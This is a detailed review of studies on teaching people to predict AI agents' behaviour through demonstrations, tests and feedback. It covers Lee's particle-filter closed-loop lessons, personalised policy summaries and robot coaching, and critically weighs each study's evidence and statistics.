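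The gains and losses were again mostly in the skateboard game, where the skateboard's value depends on how far away it is and how far the agent still has to travel. In that game, examples chosen against expected beliefs raised the score on hard tests from 27% to 49% but lowered it on easy tests from 77% to 59%. Lee found no significant difference in the delivery game, so the mud example explains the method well but provides little evidence that the method works better than the old one.

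In *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations* (2024), Lee attributes the losses to the lesson challenging people too early, without checking what they had understood. The program updated its model of each learner as if they had drawn the right conclusion from every example, so someone who missed the first point about mud still went on to the next demonstration.

This problem is much easier to avoid when the learner is another program. In *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021) choose the demonstration with the highest ratio of its probability under the teacher's policy to its probability under the learner's. If the teacher would take a certain route 90% of the time and the learner only 30%, that route has a ratio of 3 and is shown before a route with a ratio of 2. They tested this in simulated driving and navigation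 tasks, where the teacher can read the learner's current policy directly. A teacher has to estimate a human learner's policy from their answers, which is why Lee and colleagues later added tests and remedial teaching to the lesson.

### Judging whether an agent has improved

People who already know an agent face a related problem when its policy changes. Summaries of the most important moments may not help them much, because two agents can act alike in those moments and still differ greatly in overall ability (Amitai and Amir, 2021, *I Don't Think So*).

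Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this in *Assessing Policy Updates*, with 280 people and an agent that collects coloured balls on a grid. The agent gains 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and loses 2 for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected actions they disagreed with. The program then proposed a replacement, the policy from a pre-trained set that best matched the corrections. Such an update could still make the agent worse on other boards.

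One group received only a notice that the agent had changed, and the new policy took over automatically. The other three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups saw the policies on the board where its members had given the corrections, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the policies' scores differed most. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score over 18 boards.

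When an update was harmful, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the original board. For helpful updates, the two groups differed little. People who saw the original board were better at judging performance on that board alone, recognising 89.8% of improvements, compared with 77.7% for the other group. They also felt they could see more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent, although the two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations overall.

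People who saw the largest differences also ended up with the best agents, which averaged 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 for people who saw random boards and 8.11 for people who saw no demonstrations. The comparison with the last group is not quite fair, because they had no chance to reject a bad update.

A single board with a large difference can also mislead, since the policy that scores much higher there may still be worse on average. To find that board, the program must be given the user's way of scoring policies. In the experiment, the researchers fixed the scoring rule and explained it to everyone, so the program could have chosen the better policy by itself. Where nobody can write down the user's preferences, the program would need another way to select the board, such as looking for situations in which the two policies disagree, as Amitai and Amir do.

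## A delivery robot that tests its learners and reteaches what they missed

In Lee's first three experiments, every lesson followed a plan fixed in advance (open-loop teaching). Lee and colleagues then used the same delivery robot to develop closed-loop teaching, which adapts to the learner's answers. Their program asks questions during the lesson, corrects wrong answers, and reteaches the missed point before moving on.

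### From a wrong answer to a new example

The program breaks the robot's reward function into small points, which education researchers call knowledge components. Each point is one limit on the reward weights (a half-space constraint), such as "crossing mud is penalized at least as much as taking two steps". Related points, such as the lower and upper limits on the penalty for mud, make up a lesson.

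The mud lesson starts with the two familiar maps, on which the robot makes a two-step detour around mud but not a four-step one. The learner then takes a diagnostic test, drawing the route they expect the robot to take on a new map. The program picks a map that looks unlike the demonstrations and contains distracting clutter, so that copying an earlier route won't work.

Suppose the direct route on the test map takes five moves and crosses one muddy square, while the dry route takes seven moves. The robot would lose 8 points on the direct route and 7 on the dry one, so it goes around the mud. If a learner draws the direct route, they are immediately shown the robot's route as a correction.

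The program then compares the two routes to find the point that the learner missed. The counts of mud crossings, recharges and steps are (0, 0, 7) for the robot's route and (1, 0, 5) for the learner's. The robot's route is better only if the penalty for mud is at least that of two steps, so this is the point to teach again. A learner who made the opposite mistake, drawing a four-step detour where the robot drives through the mud, would need to be taught the upper limit instead. The learner may also have missed something more basic than either limit that isn't part of the lesson. For example, someone who crosses mud when an equally long dry route is available hasn't grasped that mud carries any penalty.

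The program then gives a remedial demonstration, which shows the robot applying the missed point on a map with as little clutter as possible. It follows this with a remedial test, again on a cluttered map. If the learner answers correctly, the next lesson can begin. If not, the program stops giving demonstrations and continues with remedial tests and corrections until the learner gets one right. Each new mistake can change the point being tested. For example, a learner who underestimated the penalty for mud may now overestimate it.

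Lee and colleagues justify the switch to tests with the testing effect, the finding that people learn by answering questions. An earlier paper on the method, *Closed-loop Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2023), also cites evidence that learners benefit more from practice, and less from further instruction, as they become more expert. That evidence is an odd reason to withhold examples from someone who has just failed two tests in a row. The program also accepts a single correct answer as mastery, but a learner can guess correctly when only two routes look plausible.

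According to the 2023 description, the program adapts only the remedial demonstrations and tests to a person's answers. It chooses each lesson's opening demonstrations for an ideal learner who draws every correct conclusion.

### Keeping track of what the learner may believe

To choose a good remedial example, the program needs an estimate of the learner's beliefs. It keeps a large set of guesses, each of which is a complete reward function. In one guess, for instance, the penalty for mud equals the penalty for three steps, and the reward for recharging is large enough to offset two steps. Each guess is weighted by how likely the learner is to hold that belief. Statisticians call this set a particle filter and each guess a particle. At the start, the guesses have only a penalty for steps in common, because people tend to expect a robot to take the shortest route.

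After each demonstration or wrong answer, the program lowers the weights of the guesses that don't fit it. When the robot makes a two-step detour around mud, the program assumes that the learner has more or less understood the demonstration, and lowers the weights of guesses in which mud carries a smaller penalty than two extra steps. When a learner wrongly drives through the mud on such a map, the program lowers the weights of guesses in which mud carries a larger penalty than two extra steps.

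The rule for a guess x is

new weight ∝ old weight, if μ · x ≥ 0

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(κ μ · x), if μ · x < 0

Here x is the list of reward weights, scaled to length one, so all guesses lie on the surface of a sphere. The vector μ also has length one. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sides and points towards the side that fits. The product μ · x is therefore zero on the boundary and falls to −1 at the point farthest from the fitting side. The constant κ sets how strongly the program reacts. At κ = 0 the guesses' weights would never change. Lee chose κ = 2 after some trial and error, which leaves even the worst-fitting guess with e⁻², or about 14%, of the weight it would have kept if it had fitted.

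A small example shows the effect. Take three guesses, in which mud costs as much as 1, 3 or 10 steps, and leave recharging out. For the first demonstration, μ is (−1, 0, 2) divided by √5. The guess that mud costs one step is (−1, 0, −1) divided by √2. Their product is −0.32, so this guess keeps e^(−0.63), or 53%, of its weight, while the other two keep all of theirs. The program then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. Applying the rule to the whole lesson gives these weights:

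| Event | Mud costs 1 step | Mud costs 3 steps | Mud costs 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Robot makes a two-step detour around mud | 21% | 40% | 40% |
| Robot drives through mud to avoid a four-step detour | 23% | 44% | 33% |
| Learner wrongly drives through mud to avoid a two-step detour | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Remedial demonstration of another two-step detour | 20% | 54% | 26% |

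The wrong answer raises the weight of the one-step guess from 23% to 32%, and the remedial demonstration lowers it again. In the real program, a demonstration usually changes the weights more than this because it produces several limits at once.

The example also shows why the program has to keep some weight on guesses that don't fit. The 2022 method, which discarded them, would have dropped the one-step guess after the first demonstration and the ten-step guess after the second. The learner's wrong answer would then have ruled out the three-step guess, leaving none. Learners often answer as if something they were taught were false, so the program needs a model that still works when this happens. Lee's other reason is that people draw rough conclusions from examples and may leave a lesson with a belief that an exact reasoner would have given up.

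Two problems can arise as the weights change. After many updates, a few guesses may hold nearly all the weight, and the rest become useless. The program watches for this with the effective sample size:

n_eff = 1 / (sum of the squared weights)

A hundred equally weighted guesses have an effective size of 100. If one guess has half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective size is about 4. When the effective size falls below a threshold, the program resamples by drawing a new set in which heavily weighted guesses appear more often and lightly weighted ones tend to disappear. It then shifts each guess slightly at random so that the copies differ.

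The opposite problem occurs when the guesses converge on the wrong place. Suppose nearly every guess gives mud a large penalty, and the learner then drives straight through a large patch. Almost none of the guesses fit that answer, so reweighting them would barely help. The program detects this when the total weight, before rescaling, drops below another threshold. It then resets the filter by adding new guesses, mostly on the side that fits the answer. Lee took the idea from robot navigation, where a robot has to work out its position from scratch after someone picks it up and moves it.

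When a remedial example is due, the program picks 25 widely spread guesses at what the learner is likely to believe. For each guess, it works out the route the learner would expect on every available map, then selects the map on which the robot's actual route would best convey the missed point. To make this fast enough for a live lesson, Lee computed the best routes for 2,500 reward functions in advance, and the program matches each guess to the nearest one.

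The filter is reasonably engineered, but there is little evidence on how closely it follows real learners. Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling human learning of demonstration-based explanations for user-centric explainable AI*, note that researchers have rarely checked such models against data from people. They turned the filter into a simulated learner with an adjustable "understanding factor", which sets how much it learns from a demonstration. In the closed-loop version, the factor rises after each test and returns to its starting value for the next concept. They adjusted these settings by hand until the simulated learner's final knowledge came close to the test results of individual people in Lee's experiment. The model can therefore imitate quite different learners, including one who struggled with the first concept and then did very well. But because they chose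 the settings after the results were known, this is little evidence that the filter could have predicted anyone's next answer.

In *Understanding Robot Minds*, Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues (2024) extended the filter to groups whose members must all see the same demonstrations. In their example, two of three learners pass a test and one fails. The filter's guesses about the third learner move away from the correct region after the wrong answer, then back towards it after corrective feedback, because the researchers assumed that people learn from corrections. A teacher can then choose the next demonstration to suit one member, the beliefs that all members share, or the knowledge that at least one of them has. In simulations, lessons aimed at the team's combined beliefs varied less in length, while lessons aimed at individuals left members with more equal knowledge. All the learners were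 simulated, so how real groups would respond is unknown.

### The experiment with three kinds of lesson

Lee and colleagues tested the full loop online with 206 people in three groups. After they removed two people from the full-loop group, each group had 68. The open-loop group saw only demonstrations. The partial-loop group also took a diagnostic test after each lesson and received feedback on it. The full-loop group could also get remedial demonstrations and tests.

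Everyone learned two games, delivery and skateboard, again shown in plain shapes and colours. In the skateboard game, each action takes away 1 point, but a move on the skateboard earns back 0.825 points and a move along a marked path earns back 0.4875. A move on the skateboard therefore loses only 0.175 points overall.

Whether the skateboard is worth fetching depends on how far away it and the destination are. Suppose the destination is five moves away, so the agent loses 5 points by walking there. If the skateboard is two moves away in the opposite direction, the agent loses 2 points walking to it, 1 picking it up, and about 1.2 riding seven moves to the destination. The total is about 4.2, so the agent fetches it. If the skateboard is three moves away, the total is about 5.4, so the agent walks to the destination instead. A learner has to plan the whole trip to see this, whereas in the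 delivery task they can often just look at the area around a patch of mud.

After each game's lesson, participants drew the agent's route on six new maps, two easy, two medium and two hard. The table gives the average regret per test, where lower is better:

| Group | Teaching | Delivery | Skateboard | Both games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | Demonstrations only | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Partial loop | Demonstrations, diagnostic tests, feedback | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
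| Full loop | The same, with remedial demonstrations and tests | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Over both games, average regret was 43% lower with the full loop than with the open loop (p = 0.027), the only significant difference between the groups. Because the partial and full loops did not differ significantly, the experiment does not establish that remedial teaching adds anything to tests with feedback. The partial loop achieved about three quarters of the full loop's improvement over the open loop, and in the delivery task the partial and full loops had the same result.

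The benefit came mainly from the skateboard game, where the gap between full and open loop was significant by itself (p = 0.014). Lee and colleagues suggest that closed-loop teaching helps more when a policy is harder to learn. That is plausible, but the scale of the scores also affects the overall average. Because Lee rescales each game's weights separately, a mistake equal to one ordinary step adds 0.72 to the regret in the skateboard game but only 0.21 in the delivery task. Measured in steps, regret per test in the delivery task was about 1.0 for the open-loop group and 0.75 for the full-loop group, compared with about 0.86 and 0.45 in the skateboard game. The skateboard game still shows the larger improvement, but the difference between the games is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

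### How far the result can be trusted

The 2023 plan for the experiment was to mark each route as right or wrong, but Lee found no significant difference when scoring the answers this way and then switched to regret. Regret is the finer measure, and the same findings were significant when Lee divided each regret by the reward of the best route. Still, changing the measure after a null result makes a false positive more likely, and the main result's p-value of 0.027 is not low enough to offset much of that risk.

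The comparison is also uneven in how much practice weaker learners could get. All three groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, 11 for delivery and 22 for the skateboard, so the typical full-loop learner did not get more teaching. But the number varied from person to person only in the full loop. Someone who kept making mistakes there could practise well past the median, while an equally confused person in the open-loop group had to stop. A closed loop is supposed to work this way, but some of the benefit may come from giving weaker learners extra time, whatever the extra material contains.

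Lee ran the full-loop condition before the other two to find these medians, so the groups took part at different times, and earlier participants may have differed from later ones. The two exclusions probably matter less. One person made no mistakes in the diagnostic tests and so received no remedial teaching, and the other needed an unusually large number of tests. Removing the first would tend to make the full loop look slightly worse, and removing the second slightly better.

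Differences in practice also complicate the comparison. In the final test, people drew routes, which the partial-loop and full-loop groups had already done during the lesson, while the open-loop group had only watched. Lee and colleagues regard practice as part of the treatment, as it would be in a real lesson. But the study doesn't compare remedial examples chosen by the particle filter with the same number of extra examples and tests chosen at random. That comparison would be the useful one for deciding whether the filter is worth building.

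### Better answers without more confidence

People who had learned more did not report understanding more. Ratings of overall understanding did not differ reliably between the three groups (p = 0.41), nor did ratings of how much each demonstration or test had helped (p = 0.22). In the skateboard game, the open-loop group had the highest regret but also rated its understanding highest, at an average of 3.59 out of 5, compared with 3.15 for the partial-loop group and 3.29 for the full-loop group. Tests may have shown the other two groups mistakes that the open-loop group had no chance to discover before giving its ratings.

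Lee and colleagues asked learners whether the lesson was frustrating, confusing or taxing, and combined the answers into a usability score from 1 to 5. In the skateboard game, partial-loop teaching, which used tests with feedback alone, scored 2.64, significantly below the 3.21 for open-loop teaching (p = 0.006). Several people in the partial-loop group wrote that they wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Lee and colleagues think learners may get frustrated when they find out they have misunderstood something and then get no further help.

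The full loop, which does offer that help, scored 2.82 and did not differ significantly from either of the others. One of its learners still found it confusing: "Each time I thought I understood the best strategy I was proved wrong." This learner thought more examples and practice might have helped. The program's rule of withholding demonstrations after a failed remedial test may therefore be too strict for some people, but Lee did not test the loop without that rule.

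Telling people the reward weights made the loop feel clearer but did not make it much more effective. In Lee's comparison with numerical weights, the group that got both the weights and the full loop had an average regret of 0.22, compared with 0.24 for the full loop alone, and the difference was not significant. But people who got both rated their understanding higher, at 4.19 compared with 3.65. They also reported paying more attention and finding the individual demonstrations and tests more helpful. One participant wrote that a demonstration had reinforced the importance of the skateboard, while another already knew what the demonstration was meant to teach. The full-loop averages are identical in the two experiments, so Lee seems to have used the same 68 people in both, and the second experiment should not count as a replication of the first.

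### What a wrong answer may mean

The method assumes that learners work out the agent's reward function and then plan a route from it. To check the first step, Lee asked people after the tests to guess the weight of each feature. The check was lenient, because people only had to get the signs right, meaning which features gained points and which lost them. In the delivery task, 40 of 68 people in the full-loop group passed, as did 37 of 68 in the partial-loop group and 34 of 66 in the open-loop group. In the skateboard game, the figures were 37 of 68, 34 of 66 and 36 of 66, in the same order.

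Close to half of the participants therefore got at least one sign wrong, which surprised Lee. Some people may predict routes quite well without forming the beliefs that the particle filter is meant to track, for example by remembering what the agent did on similar maps. The skateboard question was also easy to misread. A move on the skateboard earns 0.825 points for riding but loses 0.175 points overall, so someone who understood this perfectly might report riding as a loss.

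The second part of the assumption, that people who know the weights can plan from them, does not hold reliably either. Lee's numbers-only group saw the exact weights throughout the test and still predicted poorly, especially in the skateboard game. Since they didn't have to infer the weights, many of their mistakes presumably came from miscounting moves, overlooking a route or not thinking far enough ahead.

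The particle filter treats every wrong route as a sign of a wrong belief about rewards, so remedial teaching can address the wrong mistake. If a learner knows that the penalty for mud is three steps but miscounts a five-move detour as six, the program will infer that they underestimate the penalty and show them another detour. Both mistakes can produce the same route, so the route alone can't show which one the learner made. The extra practice may help anyway, but the explanation of the error is wrong, and so is the updated model of the learner.

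### Asking learners to explain errors

Narayan, who worked with Admoni and Jayaraman, collected learners' reasons in writing, mainly to try two classroom methods. In self-explanation, students explain why they gave an answer. The second method, erroneous examples, has students explain and correct wrong solutions. In a study of decimals that Narayan cites, McLaren and colleagues gave middle-school pupils wrong answers based on common misconceptions, such as the idea that 0.34 must be larger than 0.9 because it has more digits. Those pupils did better on a delayed test than pupils who had only solved problems.

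Narayan used the partial loop, with demonstrations, tests and feedback but no remedial teaching. All participants saw the same fixed series of maps, taken from Lee's lessons, and only the form of the practice questions differed. The control group drew the route they expected the robot to take. The self-explanation group also wrote their reasons. The erroneous-example group saw a wrong route, wrote what was wrong with it, drew a corrected one and explained their correction. Participants in every group received feedback if they drew a wrong route.

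Narayan took the wrong routes from the incorrect answers that people had given in Lee's experiment. If more than half of the incorrect answers for a practice map were the same route, that route became the erroneous example. Otherwise Narayan looked for different routes that earned the same reward and could result from the same false belief. On one delivery map, for instance, two wrong routes cut through mud in different places on the way to the package. Both would make sense to someone who thought the penalty for mud was smaller than the penalty for two steps. Together they accounted for most of the mistakes on that map, so the more frequent one could serve as the example.

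This is an easy way to find out what learners get wrong without the program having to guess. But an error that was common among Lee's participants may be irrelevant to a learner who was never inclined to make it. The method also still infers learners' beliefs about rewards from their routes, so it can misclassify a common planning error as a misconception about mud.

Of the 39 participants, 14 were in the control group, 13 in the self-explanation group and 12 in the erroneous-example group. Narayan predicted that the erroneous examples would lead to more correct routes, lower regret and better retention, and that learners would find them more helpful but more taxing. The data supported none of the six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in correct routes or regret, either on the immediate test (p = 0.53 and 0.70) or on the delayed test a day or so later (p = 0.87 and 0.93).

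The abstract nevertheless says the findings suggest that people retain more when they see incorrect demonstrations and explain their reasoning. This rests on a small, non-significant improvement between the two tests in the groups that wrote explanations. Regret fell most in the self-explanation group, but that group also lost the most people. Only 8 of its 13 members returned, compared with 12 of 14 in the control group and 10 of 12 in the erroneous-example group. If those who returned were more motivated, their improvement might be weak evidence of the method's effect.

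Narayan acknowledges that the groups were too small and estimates that a follow-up would need at least 20 people per group, perhaps 40. Even 40 may be too few. Lee had 68 per group and found no reliable difference between the partial loop and either alternative, and the difference between two kinds of practice question may well be smaller than the difference between a lesson with tests and one without.

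Learners did not find the erroneous examples especially helpful either (p = 0.25 for the difference between groups). In pilot sessions, people tended to rate a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. Seeing the route they expected marked as wrong contradicts that belief, which may feel confusing. If so, helpfulness ratings are a poor guide for choosing corrective examples, because the ones that correct a mistaken belief could receive the lowest ratings.

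The learners' written explanations are the most useful part of the experiment. Two people sorted 363 of them by type of reasoning and agreed on 78% of those both had read. Most often, learners wrote about what features were worth and how they traded off against each other. One skipped the recharging station because the detour would lose more than it gained, and another was "testing my theory of green's value". Others said they had followed an earlier demonstration, restated the goal of the game, or said only that they felt confused or confident.

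Narayan then classified each of the 25 people in the two explanation groups by the type of explanation they gave most often:

| Most frequent type of explanation | Learners |
|---|---|
| Rewards, costs and trade-offs | 15 |
| Task instructions or the general goal | 4 |
| Own confusion or confidence | 3 |
| Imitation of earlier examples | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

The 15 who reasoned mainly about rewards also did better on the tests than most of the others. Narayan takes this as support for modelling learners as people who infer a reward function from behaviour. In Lee's 2021 experiments, more than half of the relevant comments also described weighing up rewards. Narayan's evidence is better in one respect, because these learners had to explain their answers, whereas Lee's volunteered their comments.

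The sample is small, however. With 15 out of 25, the true share of such learners could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 77%, and the test results of those 15 are compared with those of groups of one to four people. The instructions also told participants which features affected the score, which encourages explanations in terms of rewards. The link with performance could run in either direction, since people who understand the game can explain a trade-off, while those who don't may have little to write except that they are following the instructions.

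These explanations are also compatible with the wrong signs in Lee's experiment. A learner can think about rewards and still be mistaken about what they are, or know roughly that a detour is "not worth it" without having a weight in mind for each feature. The particle filter assumes something more specific, that a learner's routes follow from a consistent set of weights. Narayan's explanations could help check this, for instance by comparing what a learner wrote about the penalty for mud with the filter's guesses after the same answer, but the thesis does not make that comparison.

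## Letting the learner ask, and asking the learner

Lee's program chooses both the examples and the test questions, and it has to infer from a wrong route what the learner misunderstood. Learners could also ask about what confuses them. *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, Rice University, 2022) compared examples chosen by a program, examples requested by the learner, and a mixture of the two.

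### Three robots and 25 examples

Each of the 24 participants learned about three simulated robots:

| Robot | Number of states | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 3,200 | Avoids a pond, puts out a fire, clears debris, picks up a patient and visits the hospital, in that order |
| Navigation | 400 | Enters the closest odd-numbered door and avoids even-numbered doors and patched floor |
| Recycling | About 80,000 | Picks items off a moving conveyor belt by their assigned value, but can't reach every part of the belt |

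For each robot, participants could see 25 examples, each showing one situation and the robot's action in it. In the direct condition, a program chose all 25. In the custom condition, participants set up their own situations, for instance by moving the rescue robot or removing the fire, and saw what the robot would do. In the hybrid condition, they chose how to divide the 25 between the program's examples, which came in sequences of five, and their own. Each participant had a different condition for each robot, and the researchers rotated the conditions so that eight people learned about each robot in each condition.

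In the hybrid condition, the program chose examples by modelling a learner who was unsure which of 24 to 32 possible policies the robot followed, with the number depending on the robot. It made these policies by shuffling the robot's reward weights, so one might help the patient first and another might clear the debris first. After each example, the program used Bayes' rule to lower the probability of policies that would have acted differently. It searched for the sequence of examples that should let the learner predict the robot's behaviour in the most states. Unlike HIGHLIGHTS, which gives a fixed summary, the program modelled the viewer, but it assumed that everyone started with the same beliefs. It also set quiz questions, but didn't mark the answers or use them to choose examples.

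Afterwards, participants predicted the robot's action in 20 situations and ranked its goals. Averaged over all robots and methods, they got 75% of the actions right and scored 3.56 out of 5 on the ranking. For all three robots, participants predicted actions better in the hybrid condition than in the direct condition, with the largest gap for the recycling robot (90% against 68%). But they did no better in the hybrid condition than in the custom condition, in which the program chose nothing. The three methods did not differ significantly on either actions (p = 0.17) or goals (p = 0.22). Only participants' ratings of the learning experience differed significantly, and only just (p = 0.049).

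The experiment was too small to rank the methods. Each person's three scores also came from three robots of unequal difficulty, which makes differences between methods harder to detect. Some of the hybrid condition's advantage over the direct condition could come from a better choice of examples, because the direct condition used an older algorithm by Huang and colleagues that picks one example at a time. The researchers suggest in the abstract that interactive teaching also saves time, but they gave everyone the same number of examples and compared scores and ratings, not learning times.

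Participants liked being able to ask. Of the 24, 92% rated their own examples as important for learning, compared with 63% for the quizzes. Three quarters wanted both kinds of example and to set the proportion themselves. One warned that without custom examples, a person could go through the program's choices "without paying attention".

### Questions a learner would not think to ask

Qian and Unhelkar combined the methods because learners who rely on their own questions need to know what they don't know. Suppose someone believes the rescue robot always does the nearest task first. They place it next to the fire, with the patient farther away, and it goes to the fire. This fits both their theory and the robot's real rule. To discover the mistake, they would have to place the robot next to the patient while the fire is still burning, and someone who is sure of the theory has little reason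 to try that.

The results give little sign that learners often missed important situations. If they had, the custom condition should have done worse than the hybrid one, and it didn't. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that people may know their own gaps better than the program's model can predict them. But the tasks may have made this easy, because all the landmarks were on the screen and learners could see most of what they could vary. The researchers planned to check how much the learners' requests overlapped with the program's choices, which would be a more direct test.

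### Working out what a learner believes

In *PPS* (Personalized Policy Summarization), Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024) had the program ask the questions. The program estimates what a particular person expects the robot to do, then chooses examples to correct those expectations. The researchers considered asking people to describe their beliefs, but found that many couldn't put them into words and that the descriptions were hard to convert into a policy.

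The program starts with a list of candidate policies and assigns them equal probabilities. A new version of the rescue robot has 24 candidates, one for each possible order of four tasks: putting out a fire, clearing debris, delivering a first-aid kit and collecting medicine. The program then shows a situation and presents a multiple-choice question about which action the robot will take.

A good question is one on which the candidates disagree. Suppose four orders remain equally likely, of which two start with the fire and two with the debris. If the scene contains only a fire, all four send the robot the same way, so the answer would be uninformative. If there is a fire to the east and debris to the north, the answer rules out two of the four. The program measures the remaining uncertainty as entropy, which is 2 bits for four equally likely options and 1 bit for two. It picks the state with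 the lowest expected entropy after the answer:

question = the state s that minimises H(h | answer; s)

Here h is the candidate that the learner has in mind. The program assumes that a learner sticks with one candidate for a whole quiz, usually of four questions, and chooses each question in light of the previous answers. At the end, it works out which candidate best explains them all and updates its estimate of the learner's beliefs. With the paper's settings, the update simplifies to

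new probability = (2 × old probability + 1) / 3, for the candidate that best explains the answers

new probability = (2 × old probability) / 3, for every other candidate

Each of the 24 candidates starts at about 4%. If three quizzes in a row point to the same one, its probability rises to 36%, then 57%, then 72%. The latest quiz always counts for a third, so the estimate adjusts quickly when the learner changes their mind, but it also keeps shifting if they waver between two ideas.

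The program then calculates how much each possible example would raise the learner's belief in the robot's real policy, and shows the one with the largest effect. It updates its estimate and repeats the calculation. A learner who thinks the robot clears debris before putting out fires would see a scene with both, while one who has only mixed up the first-aid kit and the medicine would see a scene with those two.

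Like Lee's particle filter, the program allows for learners who don't absorb an example. It estimates the probability p that the learner understands what they see:

new belief = p × (belief if they understood the example) + (1 − p) × (old belief)

At first p is 0.5, and after each quiz it becomes the share of questions the learner has answered correctly so far. Suppose the program estimates that a learner gives the real policy a probability of 20% and a rival 80%, and an example rules out the rival. The estimate for the real policy would rise to 100% if the learner certainly understood the example, but with p = 0.5 it rises only to 60%, so the program may show another example against the same rival. The share of correct answers is a crude measure of comprehension, because a learner can understand every example and still be wrong about situations that none of them covered.

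### Simulated learners and real ones

The researchers first tested the program on simulated learners who either strongly believed in one candidate or were undecided between two. It estimated their beliefs reasonably well after about three quizzes. When the robot's policy changed, simulated learners learned the new policy faster from personalised examples than from standard ones. But these learners updated their beliefs by the same rule that the program assumes, so the simulations provide little evidence about whether the rule describes people.

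Real beliefs were harder to identify. In an online study, 33 people read a description of each robot's goal, such as going to the closest door but avoiding door 4, and then took three quizzes. The program, which did not have access to the description, identified the described policy for the rescue robot for 12 people and a nearly identical one for another 7. For the navigation robot, it identified the right policy for only 2 people and the most similar one for another 12. Guessing would find the right policy for about one person in each task, so the program learned something from the answers.

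Participants may have caused some of the failures, because they didn't always answer according to the description. They averaged 9.1 of 12 questions right for the rescue robot and 6.0 for the navigation robot. They may not have paid attention, or they may have known the robot's goal but been unable to work out its next move.

The main experiment took place in person with 30 students, 15 per group. Everyone saw the same six examples of a robot's policy and answered 12 quiz questions. The researchers then announced a software update that might have changed the robot's behaviour. Participants saw six examples of the new policy and answered six more questions halfway through. The program used the answers to choose examples for only one group. Neither group found out whether its answers were correct.

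The table shows the scores on the final questions about the new robot's goals and their order:

| Robot | Standard examples | Personalised examples |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 70.8% | 86.2% |
| Rescue | 76.9% | 88.5% |

The personalised group also did better on questions about single actions, including some about what the participant should do while working alongside the robot. Qian and colleagues describe the improvement on the goal questions as significant but give no p-value. The gaps are fairly large, but with 15 people per group, they could easily be much smaller if the experiment were repeated.

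It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from fitting the examples to the person, because the personalised examples were more varied than the standard ones, and variety might help anyone. The researchers could have tested this by showing some participants the examples the program had chosen for someone else.

Participants got no feedback, but they still rated the questions as fairly important for learning (5.27 out of 7, compared with 6.20 for the examples). One used the questions as a "sanity check". Given the choice, 16 of the 30 would have spent three quarters of their time on examples and the rest on questions.

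### Beliefs that are not on the list

The program can only identify beliefs on its list of candidates. For the navigation robot, the 32 candidates differ only in which of the five doors the robot may use. In the 2022 study, many participants found this type of robot the hardest to understand, although it had by far the fewest states. Qian and Unhelkar suspect that people were confused because it drives backwards. A learner who knows the right door but expects the robot to turn around first will give wrong answers, and the program, like Lee's, may then correct a mistake about the doors that the learner didn't make.

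Learners can ask about things that the programmers did not include. *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans in Integrated Virtual and Physical Training* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2024) describes a study in which 24 people learned how a robot arm on wheels sorts red and green blocks into two bins. Everyone could request examples in a simulation, and one group could also set up scenes for the real robot. One participant put a shoe on the table. Another tried a green pack of gum and green markers to see whether the robot would mistake them for blocks. The simulation contained none of these objects, so the program could not have chosen these examples.

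Both groups predicted the robot's behaviour almost perfectly in ordinary scenes (97% without the real robot and 100% with it). In scenes with unfamiliar objects, blocks in odd places or different lighting, the group with the real robot got 81% right and the other group 75%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.20). The group with the real robot also spent about four times as long learning (13.5 minutes compared with 3.4), so even a reliable difference might have come from the extra time. Qian and Unhelkar think that people without the real robot may have guessed correctly that it ignores objects it doesn't recognise. If so, it was sensible to ask about the shoe, but most people could have guessed the answer.

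### From explaining robots to coaching people

*Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) also used the group's methods to coach people during a task. It paired each participant with a simulated robot teammate. In one task they carried three heavy boxes to a truck, and in the other they rescued seven people from a flood. The partners could not talk and often could not see each other. The coaching program infers from their movements which box or rescue site each is heading for. It then compares the expected score of these plans with that of the best shared plan. If the difference is greater than the penalty for interrupting plus a set margin, the program pauses the task and recommends a move.

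Teams with the coach averaged 90.8 points in the box task, compared with 78.6 for teams without it, and rescued an average of 6.1 people, compared with 5.3. Both differences were significant, with 30 participants per group. But participants never played without the coach afterwards, so it is unclear whether they learned to coordinate better by themselves.

*ASTRID* (Qian, Bajraktari and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot tutor for nurses who practise changing the dressing on a catheter in a large vein. The tutor watches through a camera and warns nurses when, for example, their hands drop below the waist, where they may pick up germs. This is corrective feedback on a procedure that people wrote, not on a policy that a machine learned. The researchers tested the tutor with nine nurses but excluded one because the table was too low. It detected 83.5% of the seconds in which an expert saw a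 violation, and the nurses rated its usefulness at 4.7 out of 5. The trial had no control group and did not measure whether practice with the robot led to fewer mistakes.

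## Short verbal advice computed from a policy

A program can also advise people in a single sentence, which takes far less time than a lesson made of demonstrations. One research group works out what an individual has misunderstood and computes advice for that person. Another searches the records of many players for the habit that hurts their results most and gives every new player the same tip about it.

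### Finding the missing part of the reward

In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019) assume, as Lee does, that people who act badly are planning sensibly from the wrong reward function. Specifically, they assume that these people know only part of the reward function.

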